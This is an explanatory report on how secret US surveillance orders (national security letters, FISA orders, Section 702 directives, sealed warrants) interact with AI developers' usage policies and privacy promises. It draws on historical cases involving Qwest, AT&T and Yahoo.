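# Secret Surveillance Orders and AI Developers' Public Use Restrictions

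## What AI developers promise and what a secret order is

Companies that build large AI models set use restrictions, which are rules, on public web pages or in contracts, about what customers may do with the models. Several large developers have one against surveillance. Governments can demand records and technical help from communications companies, and in national security cases the law often forbids the company to reveal the demand. Telephone, email and web companies have dealt with such demands for decades. AI developers now hold similar records, because people type into chatbots much of what they used to put into emails and search boxes. How far a developer can keep its promises when a government objects became a public question in early 2026, when the US Department of Defense broke with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over the company's refusal to permit mass domestic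 surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Suppose a developer announces that nobody may use its model for mass domestic surveillance. Some months later it receives a government demand that it is forbidden to disclose. The announcement stays on the website. It may still be true, if the demand covers only one suspected spy's billing records, or the demand may have made it false. Readers cannot tell which, and the company is not allowed to tell them. How much the announcement is worth depends on what kind of commitment it was and what kind of demand arrived.

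### The kinds of commitment

The most visible kind is the usage policy, or acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may not do with a model. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) counted 127 distinct restrictions in the policies of 30 developers. Surveillance was one of the rarer ones. Seven developers named it, while 26 named disinformation. A usage policy puts duties on the customer, and the developer enforces them. Google warns users and may restrict their accounts after repeated violations, according to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025.

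Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, knew of no developer that had gone to court for damages or an injunction over its terms, and they doubted that such a suit would succeed. Copyright probably does not cover a model's outputs or its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so the developer may have no copyright in them to license. The policy also gives no rights to the people it is meant to protect, such as someone whose movements a customer tracked with a chatbot, because they never signed anything with the developer. The developer can also rewrite the policy at any time. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, lists fourteen revisions to its policy since February 2021.

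A contract term is a restriction that a particular customer has agreed to. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), the procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman explains that when the US government buys AI as ordinary commercial software, the contract starts from the vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy. Other purchasing routes leave everything to negotiation. So a developer can bind a government customer, at least in principle. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) is less hopeful about enforcement. Only the signatories can invoke the term. Under ordinary federal contracts, a company that objects to a use must typically keep performing and seek relief afterwards, usually money. It can try to terminate the contract, but by then the use has already happened.

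Some restrictions are technical. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and many also run classifiers, separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. A refusal takes effect without a court order, and Tillipman thinks that technical controls, unlike contract terms, may stop a forbidden use when someone attempts it. But training a model to refuse creates no legal obligation to anyone, and the developer can reverse that training. Developers already loosen safeguards for customers they trust. Anthropic, for example, has programmes that do so for vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Surveillance requests are also hard to recognise. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a phishing email that looks identical to a harmless one. Similarly, a request to match names across two spreadsheets looks much the same whether it comes from a payroll office or an intelligence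 unit.

Privacy promises concern what a developer does with its users' data. OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests commits the company to require a subpoena, court order, warrant or equivalent before it hands over account information, and a "valid warrant or equivalent" before it hands over content. In an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, it may disclose data without legal process. The company also promises to notify the user before disclosure, "unless prohibited by law", and to give notice once any ban on doing so ends. Users may be able to sue over a broken privacy promise, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can treat one as a deceptive practice. This makes a privacy promise easier to enforce than a usage policy, though the promise itself includes an exception for legal duties.

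Developers use safety frameworks to state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they will apply before releasing a model. These frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic misuse and loss of control, so they relate to surveillance only indirectly, as commitments to keep safeguards in place. The early ones were voluntary pledges. In 2025, California passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties. It also lets developers redact passages to protect national security.

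### What the surveillance clauses forbid

The three best-known developers word their usage policies differently. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says customers may not "target or track a person or their property without that person's consent". The ban extends to analyzing data already collected, which matters because language models add most to surveillance when they sift large stores of existing records. It also covers building or improving surveillance tools, and it names monitoring in law enforcement investigations as an example. This version took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications, informed in part by surveillance misuse the company had observed over the past year.

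Read literally, that clause is much broader than a ban on mass domestic surveillance. It also covers surveillance of a single person, surveillance of foreigners, and wiretaps that a judge has approved, since suspects do not consent to wiretaps. As an exception, Anthropic may sign contracts with certain governments that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities", provided that Anthropic itself judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes earlier exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis.

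OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization". National security, intelligence and law enforcement uses need OpenAI's review and approval, and the company may grant exceptions case by case. Even approved customers must respect a ban on mass domestic surveillance, which OpenAI sets out in a separate statement of principles. The usage policies do not define that phrase, so a customer and a critic could disagree about whether it covers running a model over location records that an agency bought from a data broker.

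Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has the shortest clause, which forbids content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent". The clause appears in a list of "dangerous or illegal activities", so a government lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover lawful monitoring. Google may also make exceptions "where harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public", but it doesn't specify who weighs the harms against the benefits.

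None of the three policies covers cases where a government compels the developer. This is partly because a usage policy governs customers, and an agency that serves a demand for records is not acting as a customer.

### Secret legal process

Secret legal process is a binding government demand, with or without a judge's approval, that the recipient may not disclose. A gag order is the legal ban on revealing the demand or its contents. Ordinary criminal subpoenas and warrants can also carry gag orders, but the best-known secret demands are made under national security law.

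A national security letter (NSL) is an FBI demand for limited customer records, issued without a judge's approval and usually with a gag. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) is the main statute for wider intelligence collection inside the United States, including the content of messages. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) considers the government's applications under FISA. It sits in secret and usually hears only the government's side. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review (FISCR) reviews the FISC's decisions.

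In a hypothetical case, an FBI field office suspects that a man is working for a foreign intelligence service and learns that he pays for a chatbot subscription. The head of the office signs an NSL asking the developer for the man's name, address and length of service, and certifies that disclosing the request could harm the investigation. The FBI sends the letter to the company's legal department, perhaps through an online portal of the kind OpenAI requires agencies to use. A lawyer checks that the letter is genuine and that the statute covers both the company and the records. She may consult outside counsel and tell the engineer who has to retrieve the data, but she may not tell the customer, a journalist, or the colleague who drafts the company's statements on surveillance. The company then sends the records to the FBI, and no judge reviews any part of this process unless the company asks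 for judicial review.

OpenAI would not break its promise of notice in this episode, because the promise makes an exception for gag orders. The words "or equivalent" in its promise about content similarly leave room for disclosure without a warrant. FISA also allows directives under Section 702, which the government uses to collect foreigners' communications under a yearly programme approval, without a warrant for each target. The policy leaves open whether such a directive counts as the equivalent of a warrant.

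### The case for secrecy, and for public authority

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A suspect who learns of an order can destroy evidence or move to another service, and a foreign intelligence agency that learns which accounts the FBI is watching also learns which ones the FBI has missed. Surveillance can be kept secret from the public and still be supervised. Congress passed FISA after its investigations exposed decades of abusive domestic spying, and the act required the agencies to get a judge's approval for much of their surveillance. Congressional committees also receive classified reports on how the agencies use the act.

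A related argument is that legislatures and courts should decide which uses are acceptable, because they answer to the public in ways that a company's policy team does not. Klyman notes that developers alone determine what counts as acceptable use and rarely disclose how they enforce their rules. Vague rules make this worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic restricts surveillance use of Claude models, fueling tensions in Washington* relays Semafor's reporting that, after Anthropic turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement, two senior officials worried it could apply its surveillance ban selectively, for political reasons. Whether or not that suspicion is justified, a company that is free to refuse lawful uses can do so for bad reasons as well as good ones. Henderson and Lemley, who have no stake in that dispute, would also rather have statutes than "private fiat"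 separate good uses of AI from bad.

Critics of secrecy reply that voters cannot correct an interpretation of the law they have never seen, and that the official who wants to carry out the surveillance is often the first to decide whether it is legal. Tillipman makes the second point about military contracts, where the government "interprets what is lawful, acts on that interpretation", and any correction comes later. Refusing to sell is also weaker than a veto, because an agency that dislikes a contractor's terms can buy elsewhere. Contractors routinely restrict what the government may do with their products, as she observes in her Washington Technology article. She would prefer that Congress and the courts settle these questions. ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute* (2026), from a Washington technology think tank, takes much the same view, and objects to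 executive pressure as well as to private contract terms.

The argument for public authority is very strong when a company defies a judge's order for one suspect's records, which few critics of surveillance defend, but much weaker when a company declines to sell a product for a purpose it dislikes. The difficult case is between these two, when a company receives a binding order based on a secret reading of the law and obeying means taking part in something the public might have forbidden had it known.

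### Three ways a promise can fail

The government may take user data without anyone misusing a model. Anthropic's policy applies to people who submit inputs to its products, so an agency could obtain a year of someone's conversations with Claude without violating the clause against tracking people. The relevant commitment is the privacy promise, which already makes an exception for valid legal process.

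The government may also order the developer to change its model or safeguards, for example by switching off a classifier for one account, training out a refusal, or keeping logs the company normally deletes. This is compelled assistance, which means technical work beyond handing over existing records. It would weaken trained refusals and safety frameworks, and US law is much less settled on how far the government can compel such work than on its power to demand data.

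A government customer may also use the model in ways the developer cannot see. Enforcing a usage policy depends on detecting violations, and Anthropic relies on a safeguards team to monitor for them. In a classified deployment, where the model runs on secret government networks, that team may be unable to see what users ask. The developer must then rely on its contract, any safeguards deployed with the model, and the customer's assurances.

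Except in emergencies, the government needs an order to take data from an unwilling company or force it to alter its model. To use the model where the developer can't see, it needs only a purchase. That use is secret because the network is classified, and there is no gag because the government demanded nothing from the developer. A developer could therefore truthfully say it had never received a secret order while analysts on a classified network were running its model over Americans' location records.

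## How a secret order reaches an AI company's user data

Suppose the man whom the FBI suspects of working for a foreign intelligence service is a foreign citizen on a temporary work visa at an American engineering firm, and has used the same chatbot account for a year. The account holds his name and payment details, the times and internet addresses of his sign-ins, his prompts and the replies, some spreadsheets he uploaded, and a "memory" of notes the service keeps about him to tailor later answers. US agencies have four main ways to get into this account without his knowing. They differ greatly in who has to approve them and how much of the account they open.

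### The warrant with a secrecy order

The ordinary criminal warrant is the only one of the four that the public has seen used against an AI company. A judge issues it if a sworn statement shows probable cause to believe that the account holds evidence of a crime. The governing statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, treats the contents of communications differently from records about them. Mondaq's *DC Circuit Court Decision Brings Attention to Stored Communications Act* gives the example of Lyft, the ride-hailing company. A subpoena, which needs no judge's approval, is enough to get a list of someone's rides, but getting the messages between rider and driver requires a warrant.

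The act covers two kinds of company. An electronic communication service lets its users send or receive messages, as an email company does. A remote computing service stores or processes data for the public, as an online backup company does. Congress wrote these definitions decades before chatbots, and it isn't obvious that typing to one counts as communicating.

The Stanford legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that it does, and that AI companies fall under at least one of the two definitions. She starts from ordinary websites, where a visitor's browser exchanges information with a server and no person is at the other end. Courts have accepted such exchanges as electronic communications for over twenty years. They have disagreed more about which parts are contents, but search queries and text typed into web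 forms have qualified. A prompt looks much like either of those, and the reply also conveys the substance of the exchange. If she is right, police need a warrant for the man's prompts, the replies and his spreadsheets, and probably for the memory, since it restates things he typed.

The government has so far acted as if it agreed. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known federal search warrant for ChatGPT user data, which Pfefferkorn examines in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*. An undercover Homeland Security Investigations agent had been chatting with the administrator of several dark-web child abuse sites, who mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the replies. The agent did not know his name, so the warrant required OpenAI to find the account behind those exact exchanges and hand over the names, addresses and payment data attached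 to it, along with details of its other conversations. OpenAI apparently complied by sending a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public.

The agent's affidavit cited the Stored Communications Act, including its provisions on the contents of communications. Pfefferkorn would treat this as a concession that the act protects chatbot users, though she acknowledges that the agent may have reused a template for email warrants. The FBI has also served a warrant on xAI for a suspect's prompts to its Grok model. That warrant is still sealed, so outsiders cannot check which statute the FBI relied on.

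The ChatGPT case suggests that OpenAI can search its stored conversations for a particular text. Pfefferkorn thinks the warrant in that case was narrow enough, because the exchange was so specific that it was unlikely to match the wrong person. But OpenAI could use the same capability to answer a warrant for everyone who had asked about a particular street address or a protest. Pfefferkorn calls this a reverse prompt warrant, and she expects attempts to obtain one because many judges have approved the equivalent for Google searches. Such a warrant would test how firmly OpenAI holds to its policy that a request must identify the accounts unambiguously.

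To keep the man from finding out, prosecutors ask the court for a secrecy order under the same act. The court can grant one if it has reason to believe that telling him would endanger someone, lead him to flee, destroy evidence or intimidate witnesses, or otherwise seriously jeopardise the investigation. The company may ask the court to quash the warrant or lift the secrecy order. In practice nobody else can, because the man doesn't know either exists.

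A warrant under this act covers only data the company already stores. To read his prompts as he types them, investigators would need a wiretap order, which has stricter conditions.

### The national security letter

The FBI official who signs an NSL must certify that the records are relevant to an authorised investigation into international terrorism or foreign spying. Relevance is a much lower standard than probable cause, and the FBI itself decides whether the records meet it.

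An NSL also gives the FBI much less of the account. The statute lists name, address, length of service and toll billing records, which in the telephone era meant records of who called whom. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2008 that this list is complete, so the FBI would not get the prompts, the spreadsheets or the memory. The FBI could argue that the sign-in log is the modern equivalent of toll records, but the log shows only one man connecting to one company, and a cautious legal department could insist on a different kind of order.

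A company that objects to an NSL can challenge it in an ordinary federal district court, which can modify the letter or set it aside if compliance would be unreasonable, oppressive or otherwise unlawful. The NSL statute applies to providers of electronic communication services and does not mention remote computing services, so an AI developer that counted only as a remote computing service could argue, as a telephone company could not, that it does not have to comply.

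### The individual FISA order

With more evidence, the FBI could seek an order under Title I of FISA, which covers electronic surveillance of individual targets. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the application needs the attorney general's approval and a sworn statement of the facts. A FISC judge must find probable cause to believe that the man is an agent of a foreign power and that he is using, or is about to use, the account in question. The finding therefore concerns whom he works for, whereas a criminal warrant depends on whether the account holds evidence of a crime.

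A Title I order works like a wiretap. It would give the FBI the user's prompts and uploads, the chatbot's replies, and any additions to its memory as they happen. To get the year of chats already on the server, the government would use FISA's physical search provisions, which set a similar test. It can request both kinds of order in one application. The president can also authorise some surveillance without a court order for up to a year, but only of channels used exclusively by foreign powers, which excludes a commercial chatbot.

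The company receives the order but not the evidence behind it. FISA has no dedicated procedure for a company to contest a Title I order, so the company would have to ask the FISC to change the order, or refuse to comply and risk contempt. The company would gain little by arguing about what kind of provider it is, because the order can bind a landlord, a custodian or any other person the court specifies.

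### The Section 702 directive

Suppose the man's visa runs out and he goes home but keeps using the account. The government could not target him under Section 702 while he was in the United States, but as a foreigner abroad he is a possible target, and no judge has to consider his case.

Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification, with rules for choosing targets, limiting what agencies keep about Americans, and searching the results. The FISC reviews the rules and either approves the certification or requires changes. The two officials can then serve directives on companies. Agency analysts pick the individual targets afterwards and identify them by "selectors" such as an email address or a phone number.

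The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Opinion and Order* (2022) quotes a directive that required a company to provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" to collect from selectors that the government "will identify from time to time". A single directive can therefore cover any number of accounts, including ones the government had not yet identified when the company received it.

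To add the man's account, an analyst must reasonably believe that he is a foreigner outside the United States and have reason to expect foreign intelligence on an approved subject. The approved subjects in early 2026 were terrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and the international drug trade, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*. emptywheel's *FISC Rules That Redacted Is Not Subject to FISA 702* (2023) notes that directives generally apply to stored data as well as data in transit. So the government could obtain everything in the account, old and new, on a weaker showing than a warrant or a Title I order would require.

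Surveillance reaches Americans mainly through other people's accounts. When a foreign target emails an American, the agencies collect the American's words too. A chatbot conversation usually has only one human in it, but the man's spreadsheets may list his former colleagues in the United States, and he may have pasted in their emails. The FBI can later search the collected material for those colleagues by name. An agent normally needs approval from a supervisor or lawyer first, but not from a judge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). According to the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, a federal district court held in December 2024 that such searches need a warrant or a recognised exception. That ruling puts the district court at odds with the FISA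 court, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) points out. The main dispute over renewing the statute is whether to add a warrant requirement.

A company can challenge a directive by petitioning the FISC. The court may change the directive or set it aside only if it fails the requirements of Section 702 or is otherwise unlawful. If the court doesn't find the petition frivolous on first review, it rules within 30 days, and the loser can appeal to the FISCR. If a company refuses outright to comply, the FISC can order it to do so and hold it in contempt. The fine is $250,000 a day, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Yahoo lost such a challenge in 2008 under the law that preceded Section 702.

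### Whether an AI company counts as a provider

The government can serve a Section 702 directive only on an electronic communication service provider (ECSP). Until 2024 the definition covered telephone carriers, electronic communication services, remote computing services, any other communication service provider with access to communications in transit or in storage, and the staff and agents of all these. FISA defines "electronic communication service" and "remote computing service" by reference to the same statutes that Pfefferkorn relies on. Her argument is therefore awkward for privacy advocates. If it is right, police need a warrant to get a chatbot user's data, but the AI company is also an ECSP, so intelligence agencies can collect from it without a warrant when the user is a foreigner abroad.

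In 2022 an unnamed company accepted a directive for one type of service but persuaded the FISC that another type fell outside the definition. The judge, whom the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse identifies as Rudolph Contreras, agreed to consider each service separately. He found that the contested service did not itself give users the ability to send or receive communications, citing among other precedents a ruling that a mobile phone does not become a communication service just because people use it to reach one. He also found that providing the contested service did not give the company the access to communications that the definition's catch-all category requires. The FISCR affirmed his ruling in 2023, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order*. The government blacked out the nature of the service before publishing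 the opinions, but NCJA's *Privacy advocates dispute data center provision in wiretap bill* cites unnamed sources who identify it as a data centre service.

Congress undid the result in April 2024. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) renewed Section 702 for two years and extended it to any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. Congress thought this wording broad enough to need exemptions for hotels and other public accommodation, homes, community facilities and restaurants. Access to equipment is enough, so the owner of an office building with a server cupboard might qualify.

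According to the Brennan Center for Justice, the administration wanted the clause to reach data centres but regarded the type of company as classified, so it deliberately proposed much wider language to hide its aim. The Brennan Center warns that a business unable to pick out one target's messages might have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) direct access to its equipment. Supporters replied in 2024 that the clause was needed to close a gap that a court ruling had opened in foreign intelligence collection. The Justice Department promised senators that it would use the clause only for the kind of company in the court case. That promise binds nobody outside the executive branch, and in February 2026 the Brennan Center still described the clause as unfixed.

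A developer that runs a public chatbot would have trouble showing that it falls outside even the older definition. Its service processes users' text by computer and stores the results for them, which is close to what the statute means by a remote computing service. The 2022 ruling doesn't help the developer on this point, because the government had not relied on that category and the court did not discuss it. The developer has a better case that it is not an electronic communication service. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court quoted an earlier decision that the term "most naturally describes network service providers", and many of its examples, such as social networks and bulletin boards, connect people with one another. A chatbot doesn't do that unless it offers group chats. Showing that it is not an electronic communication service would help the developer against an NSL, but Section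 702 would still apply as long as it remained a remote computing service.

The service-by-service rule gives developers some leeway. A company that publishes a model's weights for download holds none of the conversations people have with those copies, so it would have nothing to hand over under a directive for that product. The same may be true when a corporate customer runs the model entirely on its own machines.

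RISAA matters more for the cloud companies that rent computers to developers. If the reports about data centres are right, a host could have resisted a directive for that service before 2024 but probably could not afterwards, since it has access to the machines that hold the chats. An agency might then serve the host without telling the developer. However, the host may be unable to read what the developer has encrypted, or to tell which files belong to which user, and an agency that wants one person's chats would usually find it easier to ask the developer. All of this is inference from a statute and some heavily redacted opinions, and any ruling the FISC has made on an AI company is secret.

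### After the lapse of June 2026

Section 702 and the rest of FISA's Title VII expired on 12 June 2026. Congress had been passing short extensions while it argued over reforms. According to Michigan Public, a three-year deal looked possible until Democrats withdrew their support when President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing official known for going after the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence.

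Collection continued under transition rules that, according to the Congressional Research Service, keep existing orders, authorisations and directives in force until they expire. The FISC can still enforce directives and hear challenges to them, and companies that comply keep their protection from lawsuits. Lawmakers and congressional aides have said that in March 2026 the court approved the programme for a year, but the government had not published the order by late June. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives 17 March 2027 as the last day of collection.

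In 2008, the FISC held that similar transition wording had kept directives in force after an earlier law expired. Some commentators expected companies to resist orders under an expired statute, but the Brennan Center argues that companies have "zero incentive" to stop cooperating, since compliance carries no legal risk and refusal could bring heavy fines.

AI developers may be in a different position from older companies, because some of them may never have received a directive before June. The transition rules preserve directives "issued" under Section 702. A developer that received its first directive in October 2026, for example, could argue that the power to issue it had lapsed. The government would answer that the yearly authorisation remains in force, and with it the power to direct companies. A company that already had a directive could not make this argument about new targets, because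 the directive lets the government keep adding selectors.

Supporters in both parties want to restore Section 702 before the new Congress takes office in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan by the Republican senator Mike Rounds to attach it to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, has urged action this year because he expects "a very different 702" from the next Congress. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and more than 25 other organisations wrote to oppose the plan, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards combining the defence bill with a stopgap spending measure and said the text might appear that weekend, according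 to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). Negotiators had not yet published anything showing whether the bill included Section 702.

Whether and how Congress renews Section 702 will affect AI companies and their hosts. One House bill would restore it unchanged, including the RISAA definition, while a Senate bill would narrow that definition and require warrants for searches about Americans. If Congress passes neither, the government will generally need a Title I order after March to make an American company hand over the chats the man types abroad. That order requires probable cause that he is a foreign agent.

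## What telecom and web companies did when they were served

The best-documented decisions by telephone carriers date from the autumn of 2001, when the government was asking for help but had not yet ordered it. On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect international calls and emails without FISA orders, along with bulk records of who had contacted whom. The agency needed access to the carriers' networks to do this. In a 2009 working draft, which the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, the NSA's inspector general described how the agency got that access.

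NSA staff told companies that taking part was voluntary. The draft identifies the companies only by letter. Companies A, B and C agreed within days, and together they could give the NSA about 81% of the international calls into and out of the United States. Before the president signed anything, Companies A and B had contacted the agency to ask how they could help. Company B also offered records of domestic calls, but the NSA had no authority to accept them and sent the company to the FBI.

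Two other companies were more careful. The general counsel of Company G wanted to consult an outside lawyer, and the NSA stopped seeking the company's help because it thought telling more people was too risky. Company F, an internet provider, asked for a letter from the attorney general certifying that the programme was legal. Its chief executive apparently agreed to help, but the company never took part because it feared lawsuits. The draft contains no sign that the NSA punished either company.

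Company C had second thoughts after cooperating for more than a year and a half. In June 2003, citing its legal liability, it asked the attorney general for a written opinion that the programme was lawful and an instruction to comply. Two months later, he replied by letter that the request was lawful and directed the company to comply. Companies may ask for such orders simply to protect themselves in court.

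### Qwest and the retaliation claim

Qwest, a carrier based in Denver, became famous for refusing to give the NSA its customers' call records. In May 2006 USA Today reported the refusal and said that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had handed over their customers' records after the September 2001 attacks. Verizon and BellSouth disputed this, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm that either had a contract with the NSA. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive at the time, said in a statement carried by CBS News that Nacchio refused after learning that the officials had no legal authority for the request and did not want to use any legal process. According to the USA Today article, as reposted by Daily Kos, Qwest's lawyers suggested that the NSA go to the FISA court. One source recalled that the NSA declined because the court "might not agree with them".

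According to the inspector general's draft, the NSA asked Company E in early 2002 for call records to help protect the Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. The company's chief executive agreed on 11 February, and staff proposed a way of copying the records to the NSA, but the general counsel decided against it after further talks in 2003. Qwest was the local telephone company in Utah and is the obvious candidate for Company E. If it was Company E, Nacchio agreed to at least one NSA request.

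Nacchio's claim of retaliation arose in his prosecution for insider trading. A jury convicted him on 19 counts in April 2007. He had wanted to tell the jury that he was optimistic about Qwest in 2001 because he expected large secret contracts, and that the NSA withheld them after he turned down a request at a meeting on 27 February 2001, according to ABC News's *Ex-Qwest CEO* (2007). *Wiretap request sought pre-9/11*, by Nakashima and Eggen, put the contract he said Qwest had lost at $200 million. Government filings unsealed in October 2007 contradicted him, according to Henson's *Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations* (2007).

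No court settled the matter. The trial judge excluded the classified evidence, and an appeals panel found "no error" in that. Technology Liberation Front's *So Much for Relying on Valleywag* (2008) reproduces and criticises the passage containing that finding. The panel reasoned that an executive who knows secret bad news about his company can't lawfully sell its shares, even if he also expects secret good news. The panel overturned the conviction on other grounds, but the full court reinstated it.

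In July 2001, according to CBS News, the NSA gave other companies a contract that Nacchio had expected Qwest to win. That was before the September attacks, so it cannot have been punishment for refusing the call-record requests that followed them. Nacchio's claim of retaliation therefore concerns a different refusal from the one that made Qwest famous. The claim remains possible but unproven, and the government blacked out what it had asked for in February 2001.

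### AT&T's secret room and the immunity law

The clearest public evidence of AT&T's cooperation came from Mark Klein, a retired technician. He took documents to the San Francisco office of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) on 20 January 2006, according to a court declaration by Bankston, one of its lawyers. The documents showed equipment in an AT&T building that split the light in fibre-optic cables and sent a copy of the traffic to a locked room. EFF's *Technician Describes Secret NSA Room at AT&T Facility* (2006) also claims that the NSA could read the email of "anyone and everyone it chooses". Klein's evidence of the copying was strong, but he had no way of knowing what the NSA searched for or kept.

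EFF sued AT&T on behalf of the company's customers on 31 January 2006, in Hepting v. AT&T. The government asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that a trial would expose state secrets. He refused that July because officials and AT&T had already made so much public. While the appeal was pending, Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008, which created Section 702 and gave the carriers retroactive immunity.

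Under the immunity provision, a judge had to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified one of several facts and substantial evidence supported the certification. One was that the company had received a written request from the attorney general or the head of an intelligence agency, indicating that the president had authorised the activity and that someone had determined it was lawful. Another was that the company had not helped at all. The attorney general could keep secret which fact applied, so a dismissal didn't reveal whether the company had taken part.

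Between October 2001 and December 2006, the NSA sent five companies 147 letters requesting their help. In the earliest letters, the NSA said that the president had authorised the help and the attorney general had agreed. Wiretap law already protected a company that held a formal certificate from the attorney general saying that no warrant was necessary. According to the inspector general's chronology, Companies A, B and C received their certificates on 24 January 2006, more than four years after they started helping. The 2008 act made the earlier letters sufficient for protection.

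Supporters of the act argued that the carriers had acted in good faith in an emergency, and that punishing them would make companies hesitate to help in future. Opponents answered that companies ought to hesitate when a request is illegal. The judge dismissed Hepting in 2009, an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012. No court decided whether AT&T had broken the law.

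### The secret meaning of "relevant"

The New York Times exposed part of the president's programme in December 2005. Soon afterwards one of the carriers, uneasy about handing over call records on the president's authority alone, told the NSA it would prefer a court order. The Justice Department turned to Section 215 of the Patriot Act, under which the FISC could order a business to produce records relevant to an authorised terrorism investigation. The court signed the first such order for bulk telephone records on 24 May 2006. The order gave the NSA essentially the same records as before, with tighter limits on access and more reporting to the Justice Department.

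Nearly all of those records concerned people with no connection to terrorism. The government argued that analysts could find unknown contacts of known suspects only by searching everyone's calls, so the whole collection was relevant. On this reading, "relevant" hardly limits anything. The government also relied on Smith v. Maryland, a 1979 Supreme Court decision that the Constitution doesn't protect the numbers a person dials because the telephone company already has them. A FISC opinion reproduced in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review's *FISCR 18-01 Amicus Appendix* (2018) treats Smith as still controlling.

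The legal interpretation stayed secret for seven years. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew of it from classified briefings, could say only that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out. In June 2013 The Guardian published a leaked order that required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over all its call records every day. That August a FISC judge, Claire Eagan, noted that no company had challenged one of the bulk orders.

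A company that newspapers identified as Verizon brought the first known challenge in January 2014. A federal judge in Washington had just found in a customer's lawsuit that the programme was probably unconstitutional, and the company asked the FISC whether that ruling changed its duties. The court ruled in March that it did not, and published its decision in April. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled in a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that Section 215 had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended bulk collection under that section the same year.

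The FISC's repeated approvals are weak evidence that the reading was sound, because the judges had heard only the government's side. The carriers could have argued the other side at any time after 2006, whereas the ACLU, a Verizon customer, could do so only after the leak.

### Yahoo's challenge

Yahoo contested its surveillance directives in court. The Protect America Act of 2007, the temporary law that preceded Section 702, let officials direct companies to help collect the communications of people abroad. Yahoo received its directives on 8 November 2007 and refused to comply the same day. Its lawyer, Marc Zwillinger, explained why in a letter attached to the *Declaration of Matthew G. Olsen* (2014), a sworn statement by a Justice Department official.

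Zwillinger argued that the directives could reach Americans' messages without a warrant and that the law allowed too little review by a judge. He also worried that Yahoo could be sued. The act protected companies from lawsuits, but it was due to expire in February 2008, while a directive could last a year. He cited the pending lawsuits against AT&T and other telephone carriers and wrote that complying without a court order carried "an unacceptable level of liability risk". Those lawsuits gave Yahoo a reason to resist, and eight months later Congress removed most of that reason for future directives.

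Yahoo had to argue its case without seeing, even in summary, a classified appendix that the government gave the court. The appendix was longer than the material both sides shared, and it contained an earlier FISC decision on the procedures Yahoo was challenging. According to ZwillGen's *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014), written by Yahoo's lawyers, the government also assured the review court that it kept no database of Americans' incidentally collected messages, a claim Yahoo had no way to check.

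The FISC ruled against Yahoo on 25 April 2008 in a 98-page opinion. Zwillinger could read a redacted copy at the Justice Department on 29 April, but he could not take notes on the page that described what Yahoo would have to do. He received his own copy on 5 May, with a demand that Yahoo say by six that evening whether it would comply. The government allowed one more day. Yahoo then said it would do nothing until the court had decided whether to suspend the order during an appeal.

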